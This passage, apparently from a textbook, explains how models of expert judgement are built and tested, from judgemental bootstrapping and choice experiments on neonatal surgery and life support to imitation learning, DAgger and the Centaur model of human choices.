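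G and Re can't be calculated without recorded outcomes, so both reviews had to leave out tasks that lacked them. The evidence for judgemental bootstrapping therefore comes from tasks where a builder could have fitted an outcome model instead. It seems reasonable to expect that removing inconsistency will also help where outcomes are missing. But a builder can't measure C without outcomes, so they can't tell whether the model is also removing useful parts of the expert's judgement.

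### Whether the expert's weights matter

A model of an expert's judgement may beat the expert because almost any sensible weights would, rather than because it has captured the expert's knowledge without the errors. Dawes and Corrigan tested this possibility in 1974 by giving factors random positive weights and using the same set for every case. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that these random formulas on average matched or beat human judges across five different tasks. Putting the factors on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights is also a good default.

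The reason is that weighted sums of the same factors tend to resemble one another. Take two factors on a common scale that correlate at 0.3. A score that gives the first factor three times the weight of the second correlates at 0.94 with a score that weights them equally. Even if the factors don't correlate at all, the two scores still correlate at 0.89. Getting a direction wrong is much more serious. Weights of 1 and −1 produce a score that has no correlation with the equal-weight score. (For Anna's formula, someone would first have to know that debt counts against an applicant.)

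A high G is therefore weak evidence of skill, because someone who knows only which factors are good signs and which are bad can often achieve one. Karelaia and Hogarth found that, after allowing for differences between the tasks, experts' weights matched the outcome no better than novices' weights did. The experts' advantage was that they applied their weights more consistently.

Yu and Kuncel tested random weights on records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had scored each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then combined the seven scores into an overall rating of fit for the job. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with several formulas that used the same scores. For one comparison, they drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights and applied each set to every candidate. For another, they drew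 new weights for each candidate, to simulate a judge with no consistent policy. The table gives the correlations with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, averaged over the 10,000 draws for the random weights.

| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, sample 1 (195) | Company B, sample 2 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
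| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weights fitted to job performance | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, all 10,000 consistent formulas beat the psychologists in both samples, and at Company A, 77 per cent did. On average, the psychologists at Company B did about as well as formulas whose weights changed at random from one candidate to the next.

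These results look worse for expertise than they are. The psychologists produced the seven scores as well as the overall rating, so even the random formulas depended on their skill in judging leadership or motivation. Only the size of the weights was random, since Yu and Kuncel made them all positive. They also pooled the psychologists at each company, so two psychologists who followed different policies would look inconsistent together even if each was perfectly consistent. Missing outcomes may also bias the comparison, because supervisors can rate only people who got the job. If the companies hired mostly on the psychologists' overall ratings, those ratings would vary less among the people hired than among all candidates, which would lower the psychologists' correlation more than the formulas'.

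The comparison favours the fitted weights in the last row, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and scored them on the same people. The fitted weights would probably do worse on new candidates, and equal weights might match them in the smaller samples. A bank with only a couple of hundred completed loans should therefore test its outcome model against equal weights on held-out borrowers before assuming the fitted weights are better.

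A builder most needs bootstrapping when outcomes are missing. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to imitate that situation in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. They recruited 1,440 people in the United States through an online labour market and asked them to estimate average monthly high temperatures in three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Participants got no feedback, but the researchers had the real temperatures to check the estimates against. Half the participants could also look at a temperature curve for an American city of their choice.

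Hardy and colleagues then replaced each person's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them. This reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people working unaided, whose estimates were off by 16.1 degrees on average, and by 0.63 degrees for those who had seen an American curve. Smoothing helped most for southern cities, and its benefit was unclear for American ones. Seeing the American curve lowered the average error much more, to 12.7 degrees.

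The fitted curves improved accuracy by about 5 per cent. Hardy and colleagues got a similar improvement with a cruder method, replacing each month's estimate with the average of the same person's estimates for the months before and after. This suggests that the curves helped by smoothing out erratic answers rather than by uncovering a policy in them. The curves covered the same months and cities as the estimates, so the experiment didn't test whether a model of a person's judgements works for a new city.

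Knowledge improved estimates in a way that smoothing could not. For southern cities, participants who scored in the top tenth on a weather quiz greatly improved on the American curve they had chosen, while participants in general did little better than if they had copied it. The most obvious correction is to the seasons. If someone thinks July is hot in Sydney, a smooth curve through their estimates will still put summer in the wrong half of the year.

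These studies suggest that when a model of an expert predicts outcomes better than the expert does, it does so mainly because it is consistent, with the exact weights contributing much less. The expertise lies mostly in choosing the factors, knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and in many jobs judging how a case scores on them. A builder who claims that Anna's fitted weights capture expertise beyond this should show that they beat equal weights on held-out borrowers.

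This conclusion applies to predicting outcomes, not to choices such as who gets a kidney. For that choice, the builder wants to find the weights themselves, because they express how much waiting should count relative to expected survival. Equal weights would also be a moral position. The choice of weights matters even when two formulas give highly correlated scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two formulas that correlate at 0.94 still rank about one pair of patients in nine in the opposite order, which changes who in that pair gets the kidney.

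## Building a readable model from experts' choices

To learn how much weight experts give to a factor, such as a transplant patient's waiting time, it is safer to work it out from cases they decide than to ask them. In the salary study, a regression on the faculty members' decisions described their weights better than they did themselves. Anna's bank has 2,000 of her decisions on file, but where a decision is rare, the builder has to invent the cases. A choice experiment is a set of such cases, which the builder shows to experts so that their answers reveal the weights they use.

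Econometricians have long used choice experiments to predict what large groups of consumers, citizens or patients will choose. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a small group of experts in an experiment on surgery for newborns. The title stands for Behavioral Artificial Intelligence Technology, but the model is an ordinary logit, the kind of weighted sum that gave Anna's log-odds.

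The babies have necrotising enterocolitis, a disease of the intestines that mainly affects very premature infants. Between 30 and 40 per cent of preterm babies with the diagnosis need emergency surgery and will die without it. But up to half die during or soon after the operation, and more than 75 per cent of cases involve lasting problems, such as damage to the brain's development. The alternative is comfort care, which eases the baby's suffering until death. The doctors have to recommend one or the other to the parents.

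An outcome model would not help much here. *Surgical outcomes for necrotizing enterocolitis in Dutch infants* found no factor known before the operation that significantly predicted death within 30 days among babies born before 26 weeks. As with the kidney, even good predictions would leave a value judgement to make. Past decisions are also scarce. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university hospital in Groningen sees only 10 to 20 of these babies a year. Fifteen doctors who each judge 35 invented cases produce 525 decisions, and the hospital would need at least 26 years to see that many real cases.

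### From a decision to a set of cases

Experts start by naming the factors. In Groningen, two paediatric surgeons and two neonatologists (doctors who treat newborns) settled on 14, including gestational age (the length of the pregnancy), birth weight, the prognosis from a brain ultrasound, other conditions present from birth, and what the parents wanted. The doctors also set a range for each factor, such as 24 to 30 weeks for gestational age, so the experiment provides no evidence about babies outside those ranges.

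Some of the factors are already judgements. The cases say whether the ultrasound suggests a bad, intermediate or good prognosis, rather than describing what the image shows. Van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues deliberately kept such wording when they repeated the experiment across the Netherlands in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (2023), because doctors usually form such a conclusion before they weigh it. The drawback is that two doctors may describe the same baby differently, and the model doesn't capture the skill of reading the image.

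Next the builder chooses the form of the model. In a plain weighted sum, every step up in a factor counts the same, and no factor changes the importance of another. Ten Broeke and colleagues kept the sum but gave five of the factors a separate weight for each level, so that going from 24 to 26 weeks could count for more than going from 26 to 28. The other nine factors had one weight each.

The 14 factors can combine in about 5.7 million ways, and no doctor will judge more than a few dozen, so software selects the cases that will reveal the most about the weights. An answer is most informative when yes and no are equally likely. In a logit model, the information in a yes-or-no answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. A case that splits the doctors evenly gives about as much information as five cases on which 95 per cent of them agree. The software needs rough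 estimates of the weights to find such cases, and a pilot can supply them.

Invented cases can also separate factors that usually go together. In hospital records, the lightest babies are mostly those born earliest, so it is hard to tell whether doctors were responding to weight or gestational age. The model builder can vary the two separately in invented cases, but the combinations must be realistic. For example, Van Varsseveld and colleagues ruled out a 1,500-gram baby born at 24 weeks because doctors would never meet one.

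The format of the question should match the real decision. The Dutch doctors considered one baby at a time and said whether they would recommend surgery. Showing two patients together makes more sense for a decision about scarce beds. In Street, Street and Flynn (2021), *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, 306 Australians each saw 14 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the last intensive-care bed in a pandemic. The researchers divided the pairs into seven sets and gave each person one set at random, so they could use far more pairs than any one person would tolerate.

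### Fitting and reading the weights

Eleven neonatologists and four surgeons answered the 35 questions about newborns. For each case, the logit model turns the 14 factors into a probability that a doctor recommends surgery:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's describe the case, the b's are the weights, and V is the log-odds. A factor with a separate weight for each level has one x per level, which is 1 if the baby is at that level and 0 otherwise.

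As with Anna's formula, the computer looks for the weights that make the actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Multiplying the probabilities of 525 answers would give a vanishingly small number, so the computer adds up their logarithms instead:

LL = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

In this sum, y is 1 if the doctor recommended surgery and 0 if the doctor recommended comfort care. If the model gives surgery a probability of 80 per cent, a recommendation of surgery adds ln 0.8, or −0.22, to the total, and a recommendation of comfort care adds ln 0.2, or −1.61. The computer adjusts the weights in small steps until no further change raises the total.

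If every weight were zero, each answer would have a probability of one half, and the total would be 525 × ln 0.5, or −364. For the fitted model, the total was −245. McFadden's ρ², a common measure of fit, is 1 minus the ratio of the second total to the first. Ten Broeke and colleagues report a value of 0.32, and researchers conventionally call values between 0.2 and 0.4 good. The model gave the doctors' actual answers a typical probability of 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

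The constant was −8.830, which puts a baby at the bottom of every range very close to zero. These are some of the weights that raise the log-odds from there:

| Change in the case | Added to the log-odds | Odds of recommending surgery multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Born at 26 weeks instead of 24 | 1.656 | 5.2 |
| Born at 28 weeks instead of 24 | 1.851 | 6.4 |
| Born at 30 weeks instead of 24 | 2.859 | 17.4 |
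| Parents doubtful about surgery instead of favouring comfort care | 1.729 | 5.6 |
| Parents favouring surgery instead of comfort care | 2.154 | 8.6 |
| Good prognosis from brain ultrasound instead of bad | 2.782 | 16.2 |
| Girl instead of boy | 0.020 | 1.0 |

Suppose the model gives an 18 per cent chance, or log-odds of −1.52, that a doctor would recommend surgery for a baby whose parents want comfort care. If the parents wanted surgery, the log-odds would rise by 2.16 to 0.64, a 65 per cent chance. The same increase in log-odds changes the probability less at the extremes, raising a 1 per cent chance to 8 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to 99 per cent.

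The builder then shows the weights to the doctors, who can argue about them. In this model, the parents' preference for surgery over comfort care counts for more than the difference between birth at 24 and 28 weeks, but for less than the difference between 24 and 30. Doctors who think parents' wishes should decide most of these cases can debate that weight with doctors who think those wishes should only break ties. The table also shows that four-fifths of the effect of the parents' preference comes from the step between wanting comfort care and being doubtful. These doctors therefore treated doubtful parents much like parents who wanted surgery, which some of them might be uneasy to learn.

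They should treat the exact numbers as approximate, however. Van Varsseveld and colleagues invited 109 specialists across the country, and 62 answered. In their model each step in the parents' preference added 0.65, so going from comfort care to surgery added 1.30 and would raise an 18 per cent chance to only 45 per cent. Some of the gap between this model and the first may arise because the national model forced both steps to count equally. The full effect of the ultrasound was almost identical in the two models, while that of gestational age was half as large in the national one. The baby's circulation had no statistically significant weight in the first experiment but a clear one in the second, so the first result reflected a lack of evidence rather than doctors ignoring it.

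Once the doctors are satisfied with the weights, they can use the model as an aid. A user enters the factors and sees a sentence such as "18 per cent of the experts would recommend surgery", with the factors that raised the figure in green and those that lowered it in red. Because the model is a sum, the colours accurately show how it calculated the figure.

### Testing the model on real patients

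On average, ten Broeke and colleagues' predictions were within 4.5 percentage points of the share of doctors who recommended surgery. However, the researchers measured this error on the same 35 cases they had used to fit the model's 22 parameters. A fairer test would hold back whole cases. Holding back individual answers wouldn't be enough, because every doctor judged the same cases and the model would still be fitted to other doctors' answers on them.

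Verhoeven and colleagues gave the model a harder test with the records of 40 past patients, half of whom had received surgery and half comfort care. Four senior doctors at the Groningen hospital filled in the factors from the records. The researchers fitted a local version of the model to the choices of 17 Groningen doctors and a national version to those of all 62. The local version predicted median support for surgery of 95 per cent for the babies who had surgery and 46 per cent for those who received comfort care. The national medians were 97 and 68 per cent.

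Verhoeven and colleagues counted a percentage above a cut-off as advice to operate. They set the cut-off at 76 per cent for the local version and 89 for the national one, the values at which the model was equally good at recognising babies who had surgery and babies who received comfort care. The two versions then matched 85 and 80 per cent of the hospital's decisions, but choosing the cut-offs on the same 40 patients inflates these figures. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the national version would have favoured surgery for about three-quarters or more of the babies who received comfort care, so a user who read the percentage as a majority vote would often have been wrong about what the hospital would do. The doctors who filled in the factors could also see how each case had ended, which may have influenced their descriptions.

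At least one version disagreed with the hospital on nine of the babies. Four of these babies had surgery, which the parents had wanted in three cases. The other five received comfort care, which the parents had also wanted in three cases. Parents' wishes therefore seem to have counted for more on the ward than in the experiment. This is plausible, because a doctor can overrule the parents in an invented case without having to face them.

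In another of the nine cases, the parents wanted surgery and the doctors decided against it. The baby weighed under 500 grams and had a severe infection and a platelet shortage that transfusions did not correct. The lowest birth weight in the experiment was 500 grams, and no factor described the infection or the platelet shortage. Both versions put support for surgery above 85 per cent.

Verhoeven and colleagues considered removing the parents' preference so that the model would reflect only the baby's medical condition. They noted that three of the four babies who had surgery against the model's classification died. These deaths don't show that the model was right, because all four babies would have died under comfort care. The survivor had normal cognitive development at age two, and both versions of the model had classified that baby for comfort care. They kept the preference at its existing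 weight as a compromise between removing it and strengthening it.

### Whether to continue life support

Revision can start much earlier. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) modelled the decision to continue or withdraw life support from patients in intensive care. Twenty-three doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals completed a pilot and discussed the resulting model. They wanted clearer factors, and forms that listed those factors instead of telling a story about each patient. In the main experiment, 36 of the 75 invited doctors each judged 25 cases on 12 factors.

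The doctors could choose to continue, to continue for a trial period of one week, or to withdraw. With three options, the logit model gives each one a score V and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^V(option) / [e^V(continue) + e^V(trial) + e^V(withdraw)]

The model fixes the score for withdrawal at zero and gives every factor one weight for continuing and another for the trial. The largest weights were for the values of the patient or family. If the patient or family would most likely find future physical disabilities unacceptable, the score for continuing fell by 3.28 and the score for the trial by 1.94. For example, a case in which disabilities might be acceptable could have probabilities of 50 per cent for continuing, 30 per cent for a trial and 20 per cent for withdrawal. If disabilities were most likely unacceptable in the same case, the probability of continuing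 would fall to about 7 per cent and that of withdrawal would rise to about 76 per cent.

The model's fit was 0.25 after a penalty for the number of weights. With the same penalty, the fit of the first newborn model would be about 0.27. Age was the most important factor over its full range, from 40 to 85, ahead of the patient's values.

In the planning sessions, doctors had suggested that the expected length of stay would influence the decision, but it had no detectable effect in the experiment. Thoral and colleagues suggest that doctors may give it little weight because they know they predict it badly, or that the cases lacked the details doctors would need to interpret it. A modest effect is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing runs from a 43 per cent decrease to a 57 per cent increase.

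The weights didn't differ significantly between the two hospitals, but they did between fully qualified specialists and fellows, who were still training in intensive care. After a correction for testing many factors, only the weight for the patient's frailty on admission still differed significantly, and it was larger for fellows. The raw weights of two groups are hard to compare, because a group that answers more consistently gets larger logit weights overall, and the fellows' weights were larger for nearly every factor. Comparing weights within each group avoids this problem. For fellows, one step up in frailty counted slightly more against continuing than 15 extra years of age did, while for specialists it counted about 40 per cent as much as those 15 years. But there were only ten fellows, and their model fitted 26 parameters to 250 answers.

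To keep their model simple and easy to interpret, Thoral and colleagues gave each factor the same weight at every step, even though they had found curves in the data for age, life expectancy, and lung and kidney impairment. This seems the wrong choice, because a separate weight for each level is hardly less readable, and a straight line can hide the differences a team would most like to know about. In the first newborn model, going from 24 to 26 weeks added 1.656 to the log-odds, while going from 26 to 28 added only 0.195. A straight line would have made the two steps equal. A better argument for straight lines is that 900 answers are too few to estimate many more weights, which a test on held-back cases could settle.

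Thoral and colleagues list several factors missing from their cases, including the diagnosis, staffing, pressure on beds, earlier meetings with the family and the patient's progress over time. Each case shows a single moment, whereas intensive-care doctors reassess a patient repeatedly. Doctors can still think about a factor that an experiment leaves out. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient's condition is deteriorating may imagine a disease that would explain it, so the weight for deterioration partly reflects the imagined disease. That weight may be misleading for a real patient with a different diagnosis.

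Both studies have commercial ties. The 2021 paper has five authors, three of whom were associated with Councyl, which develops and sells BAIT. Two of those three had co-founded the company. The life-support paper lists Councyl's owner, a co-founder and two employees among its authors, and the employees were two of the three people who ran the analyses. Its data and code are public, so others can check the results. The studies show that a builder can extract a set of weights from a few dozen doctors, but neither measured what happened to patients or whether doctors decided better with the model than without it.

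### Repeated answers and average doctors

Each doctor in these experiments answered dozens of questions, and answers from the same person tend to resemble one another. A surgeon who is unusually willing to operate will tend to favour surgery in all 35 cases. An analysis that treats the answers as independent will therefore overstate the precision of its estimates. The 2021 analysis was an ordinary logistic regression on 525 answers, and ten Broeke and colleagues report no adjustment for repeated answers from the same person, so their p-values are probably too small.

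In the national experiment, surgeons recommended surgery in 62 per cent of their answers and neonatologists in 57 per cent. Van Varsseveld and colleagues call the difference significant (p = 0.03). Their test compared 490 answers with 1,540, but these came from only 14 surgeons and 44 neonatologists. If answers from the same doctor correlated at only 0.1, the standard error would roughly double, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. Calculating standard errors by doctor instead of by answer would account for this correlation, though the estimates would still be rough with 14 surgeons.

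A single set of weights can also describe a group accurately without describing anyone in it. Suppose ten doctors consider a baby whose parents oppose surgery, and each doctor's log-odds of recommending it are −2, a 12 per cent chance. For five of them, the parents' support would add 4 to the log-odds and raise the chance to 88 per cent. The other five ignore the parents' views, so their chance would stay at 12 per cent. The average chance would rise from 12 to 50 per cent, giving a fitted weight of 2, which is wrong for all ten. It would be correct to report that half the experts would operate, but that would hide the fact that the baby's treatment depends on who is on duty.

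Econometricians have two standard remedies, and Street and colleagues used both on their answers about intensive-care beds. A mixed logit model lets each weight vary from person to person and estimates its average and spread. A latent class model divides people into a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the size of each group. Both need more people than a single ward has. With 15 doctors, it would be more realistic to fit a rough model to each doctor, using only the few most important factors, and look for obvious groups before averaging. A bank with 2,000 of Anna's decisions doesn't have this problem, as long as it presents the model as Anna's and not as the bank's.

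### Other readable forms

Log-odds are hard to calculate by hand, so a builder can replace them with a point score by rescaling the weights to whole numbers. Anna's formula converts exactly. An applicant gets one point for every 4,000 of income and one for every year in the job, and loses three for every 10 percentage points of debt share. A score of ten means an even chance of approval. The refused applicant gets 10 + 4 − 9, or five points. Most formulas don't convert exactly, so the builder has to check how many answers change with the rounding.

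An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. In Anna's model, the curve for debt share might stay level up to 35 per cent and then drop steeply. The model still adds up one contribution per factor, so a person can read it from three charts. Separate weights for each level, like those for gestational age, are a crude version of such a curve. More flexible curves need more answers and can fit chance patterns in the data.

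A rule list puts conditions in order and applies the first one that fits. Anna's list might refuse anyone with a debt share above 35 per cent, approve anyone else with an income of at least 45,000, and refuse the rest. This is easy to follow and explain to an applicant, but someone on 44,900 gets the same answer as someone on 20,000, and years in the job can no longer offset a low income or a high debt share. A decision tree arranges the conditions as branches. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, point out that trees can grow too deep to read, while unordered sets of rules can contradict each other. The accuracy of each form has to be measured on the task in hand.

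These methods all suit decisions with a few possible answers. A delivery driver with 20 stops has more than two quintillion possible routes, too many for a logit model to score individually. Holani and colleagues used inverse optimisation for decisions like this. Ordinary optimisation finds the cheapest plan from known costs, while inverse optimisation starts with the plans an expert chose and looks for the costs that would make them the cheapest, or nearly so.

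Experts also follow rules of thumb, which they break when the price is high enough. Holani and colleagues therefore model the expert as choosing the plan that minimises

cost of the plan − total reward for the rules it follows

The learner has to find both the costs and the rewards. It starts with a guess and uses it to compute the best plan for every past case. If a computed plan beats the expert's, the learner adds a constraint that pushes the next guess towards making the expert's plan at least as good. It repeats this until it finds no plan that beats the expert's by more than it has already allowed for. A large reward means the expert seldom breaks the rule, and a reward of zero means the rule isn't needed to explain the plans.

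Holani and colleagues first tried this on two invented planners, whose true preferences they knew. One planner assigned shifts to five workers and respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts, but only when demand was low. The method recovered the general pattern of these preferences, though not their exact values. The other planner divided 15 products among three factories to maximise the return, and never let a factory make more than five products. After 500 examples, the model with rules reproduced the plans in new cases with a relative error below 0.005, and correctly gave the most weight to total return. A model with costs but no rules gave its three possible objectives equal weight, so its weights gave no indication of what the planner wanted.

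The third test used real routes by Amazon drivers, 6,112 for fitting and 3,072 for testing. Drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next, rather than simply taking the shortest route. Amazon's zone codes look like P-12.3C, and Holani and colleagues tested rules that reward staying among zones that share parts of the code. The best first rule kept together zones that share everything but the digit after the point, and the best second rule kept together larger groups that share only the part before the point. Adding a third level of grouping made the predictions slightly worse.

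They scored the predicted routes with Amazon's own measure, on which zero is a perfect match. Using distances alone scored 0.063. Adding the two rules lowered the score to 0.0573, and learning the costs of travel between zones without any rules lowered it to 0.0571. Doing both gave about 0.053. Routes from the model without rules also crossed between the larger groups of zones 24 to 32 per cent more often than the drivers' routes did, while routes from the model with rules came within 4 per cent of the drivers' number of crossings.

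The method can only select from rules that somebody has thought of. In the factory example, the list of candidates included the true rule, which a builder working with a real planner can't count on. Holani and colleagues also compared their model only with simpler versions of itself, so these results don't show how it would perform against a neural network. The most accurate version is only partly readable. Its two rules about finishing one group of zones before the next are easy to understand, but it also has a learned travel cost for every ordered pair of zones, or 9,900 for a depot with 100 zones. The version a dispatcher could read, with distances and the two rules, scored 0.0573.

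## Training a model to imitate an expert

To build a readable model, someone has to list the factors and decide how they combine. An imitation model can find combinations that nobody thought to write down, if the expert has left enough examples. The builder starts by collecting past cases, as the expert saw them, along with the expert's answers. If a bank added notes to a file after the expert's decision, for instance about a missed payment, the builder has to remove them, or the model will learn from information the expert didn't have.

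Next the builder chooses a flexible model. For a table with a few factors, a small neural network is enough. Text and images need a large network pretrained on a great deal of both. For approve-or-refuse decisions, either kind of network can output log-odds, as the logit model does, but it computes them through many layers of units instead of one weighted sum.

The computer then looks for parameters that minimise the cross-entropy loss:

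L = −(1/n) Σ [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

Here n is the number of cases, y is 1 if Anna approved and 0 if she refused, and q is the model's probability that she approved. This loss is the log-likelihood from the newborn experiments with its sign reversed, divided by the number of answers. The first newborn model had a total log-likelihood of −245 over 525 answers, so its loss is 0.47. With more than two possible answers, the loss for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the expert chose.

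As with the logit model, the computer adjusts the parameters in small steps. If training continues too long, a large network starts to memorise individual decisions, so the builder monitors the loss on a second set of cases and stops when it no longer falls. The builder keeps a third set for the final test. All applications from one person belong in the same set, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising people from the training data.

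### Why the model gives the average answer

Suppose the bank has a large number of applications with identical files, and its experts approved 70 per cent of them. If the model gives these applications a probability q of approval, its average loss on them is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). It is negative below q = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs the experts' approval rate. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The same argument works for any other rate. For ratings on a scale, minimising the squared error has a similar effect, since the mean of a set of ratings is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them.

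If the program recommends approval whenever the probability is above 0.5, it will recommend approval for every one of these applications and agree with the experts 70 per cent of the time. That is the noise ceiling for these cases, the highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting experts who do not always answer the same case the same way. A model that copied their inconsistency by approving a random 70 per cent would agree with them only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A well-fitted imitation model therefore removes inconsistency, as a formula does in judgemental bootstrapping.

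Whether this improves the decisions depends on why the officers refused the other 30 per cent, but the model learns 0.7 whatever the reason. The officers may have been tired. Or seven officers out of ten may always approve such applicants and three always refuse, in which case the cut-off imposes the majority's policy on everyone. The officers may also have learned something in the interviews that isn't in the files.

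The cut-off also changes how many people get loans. The experts approved 70 of every 100 such applicants, but the program would recommend approving all 100, or none if the bank used the 76 per cent cut-off from the Groningen study. Showing users the 70 per cent and letting them decide would be more honest.

The model can only learn the average if it has enough cases. With too few, a flexible model may copy the expert's slips. If the bank had just five of these files, there would be a 16 per cent chance that most were refusals, and a network that fitted them closely would learn to refuse. A weighted sum is less prone to this error because it uses every application to estimate its four numbers.

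### When one decision affects the next

When a doctor adjusts a ventilator every hour, each adjustment affects the patient's condition at the next one, whereas Anna's decision about one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's file. The simplest way to imitate the doctor, called behaviour cloning, is to treat every hour as a separate case, pair the patient's condition with the setting she chose, and train the model as before.

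The expert's records contain only the conditions that arise under her own care. If the model sets the oxygen a little too low, an hour later the patient may be in a condition she would never have allowed to develop. The model has no examples of what she would do then, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the patient's condition even further from those in the records.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Let H be the number of decisions and ε the chance that the model departs from the expert in a situation she would reach herself, and suppose that each bad step costs at most 1. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, it spoils that step and every later one, which is H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected cost of at most

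ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives Ross and Bagnell's bound as min{H, εH²}, up to a constant factor, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The H is there because a model cannot lose more than every step.

With 100 hourly decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 5 in the worst case. It would be 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later decisions. Doubling the number of decisions would raise the first figure to about 20 and the second to only 0.2. A high score on separate held-out decisions can therefore be very misleading about performance over a whole course of treatment. There will be far fewer spoiled steps than in the worst case if the next adjustment usually corrects a mistake.

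The usual remedy is to ask the expert about the situations that the model reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The builder lets the model make the decisions, records where they lead, asks the expert what she would have done at each point, adds her answers to the training data and retrains. After several rounds, the data include the model's typical mistakes and how the expert would recover from them. The builder doesn't need a new loss, since *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss.

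Asking the expert during training helps only if she knows how to recover from the model's mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method can beat the H² growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training. In medicine, the builder would also need a simulator, because letting a half-trained model run a ventilator to see where it goes wrong would endanger patients.

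Decision support has some protection because the user makes each decision herself. If she overrides bad advice, the patient stays within the range of conditions covered by the model's training data. That protection disappears if she gets into the habit of accepting whatever the program recommends.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, the most ambitious imitation model of this kind so far, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants had made 10,681,650 choices, wrote out each participant's session as text, and named the collection Psych-101. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw how many points they won. In others they memorised letters, predicted the weather from tarot cards, or picked the odd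 one out of three objects.

They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and trained a set of additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They computed the cross-entropy loss only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so that the model would not also be trained to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

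For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the rest. For each prediction, the model was given everything the participant had done so far in the session. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately and test them on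 the same person's later choices.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. When they changed a familiar game about spaceships to one about magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model. When a third slot machine was added to another game, the losses were 0.42 for Centaur and 0.98 for the specialised model. Guessing at random among three options gives a loss of 1.10, so the specialised model had more or less failed to transfer, which makes the second comparison less impressive than it looks. On logical reasoning questions, which they had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

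#### What its success shows

Centaur may predict well without using the description of the task. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after finding that it still beat the specialised models when they removed crucial information from the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions entirely, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they kept only the participant's choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. However, its predictions were significantly better with the original text.

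The order to answer J is a weak test because the rest of the text showed that the participant had plainly not obeyed it, so a model trained to predict that participant's next choice correctly ignored it. The result when only the choices were left in the text is more worrying for a builder. If the bank's model is given Anna's last ten decisions, it may predict the next one partly from her recent run of decisions, which would improve its test score without giving a user any information about the applicant. Removing her earlier decisions from the input prevents this.

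Namazova and colleagues tested what happens when Centaur has to continue from its own choices instead of a person's. They illustrate the difference with a model that simply repeats the previous choice. It predicts most people quite well, since people often stick with the same slot machine, but if it plays by itself it never finds out that the other machine has started to pay better. In their version of this game, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices in the game better than Llama did. But when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine throughout. (The choices it had to predict in this game came from a simple learning formula rather than from people.)

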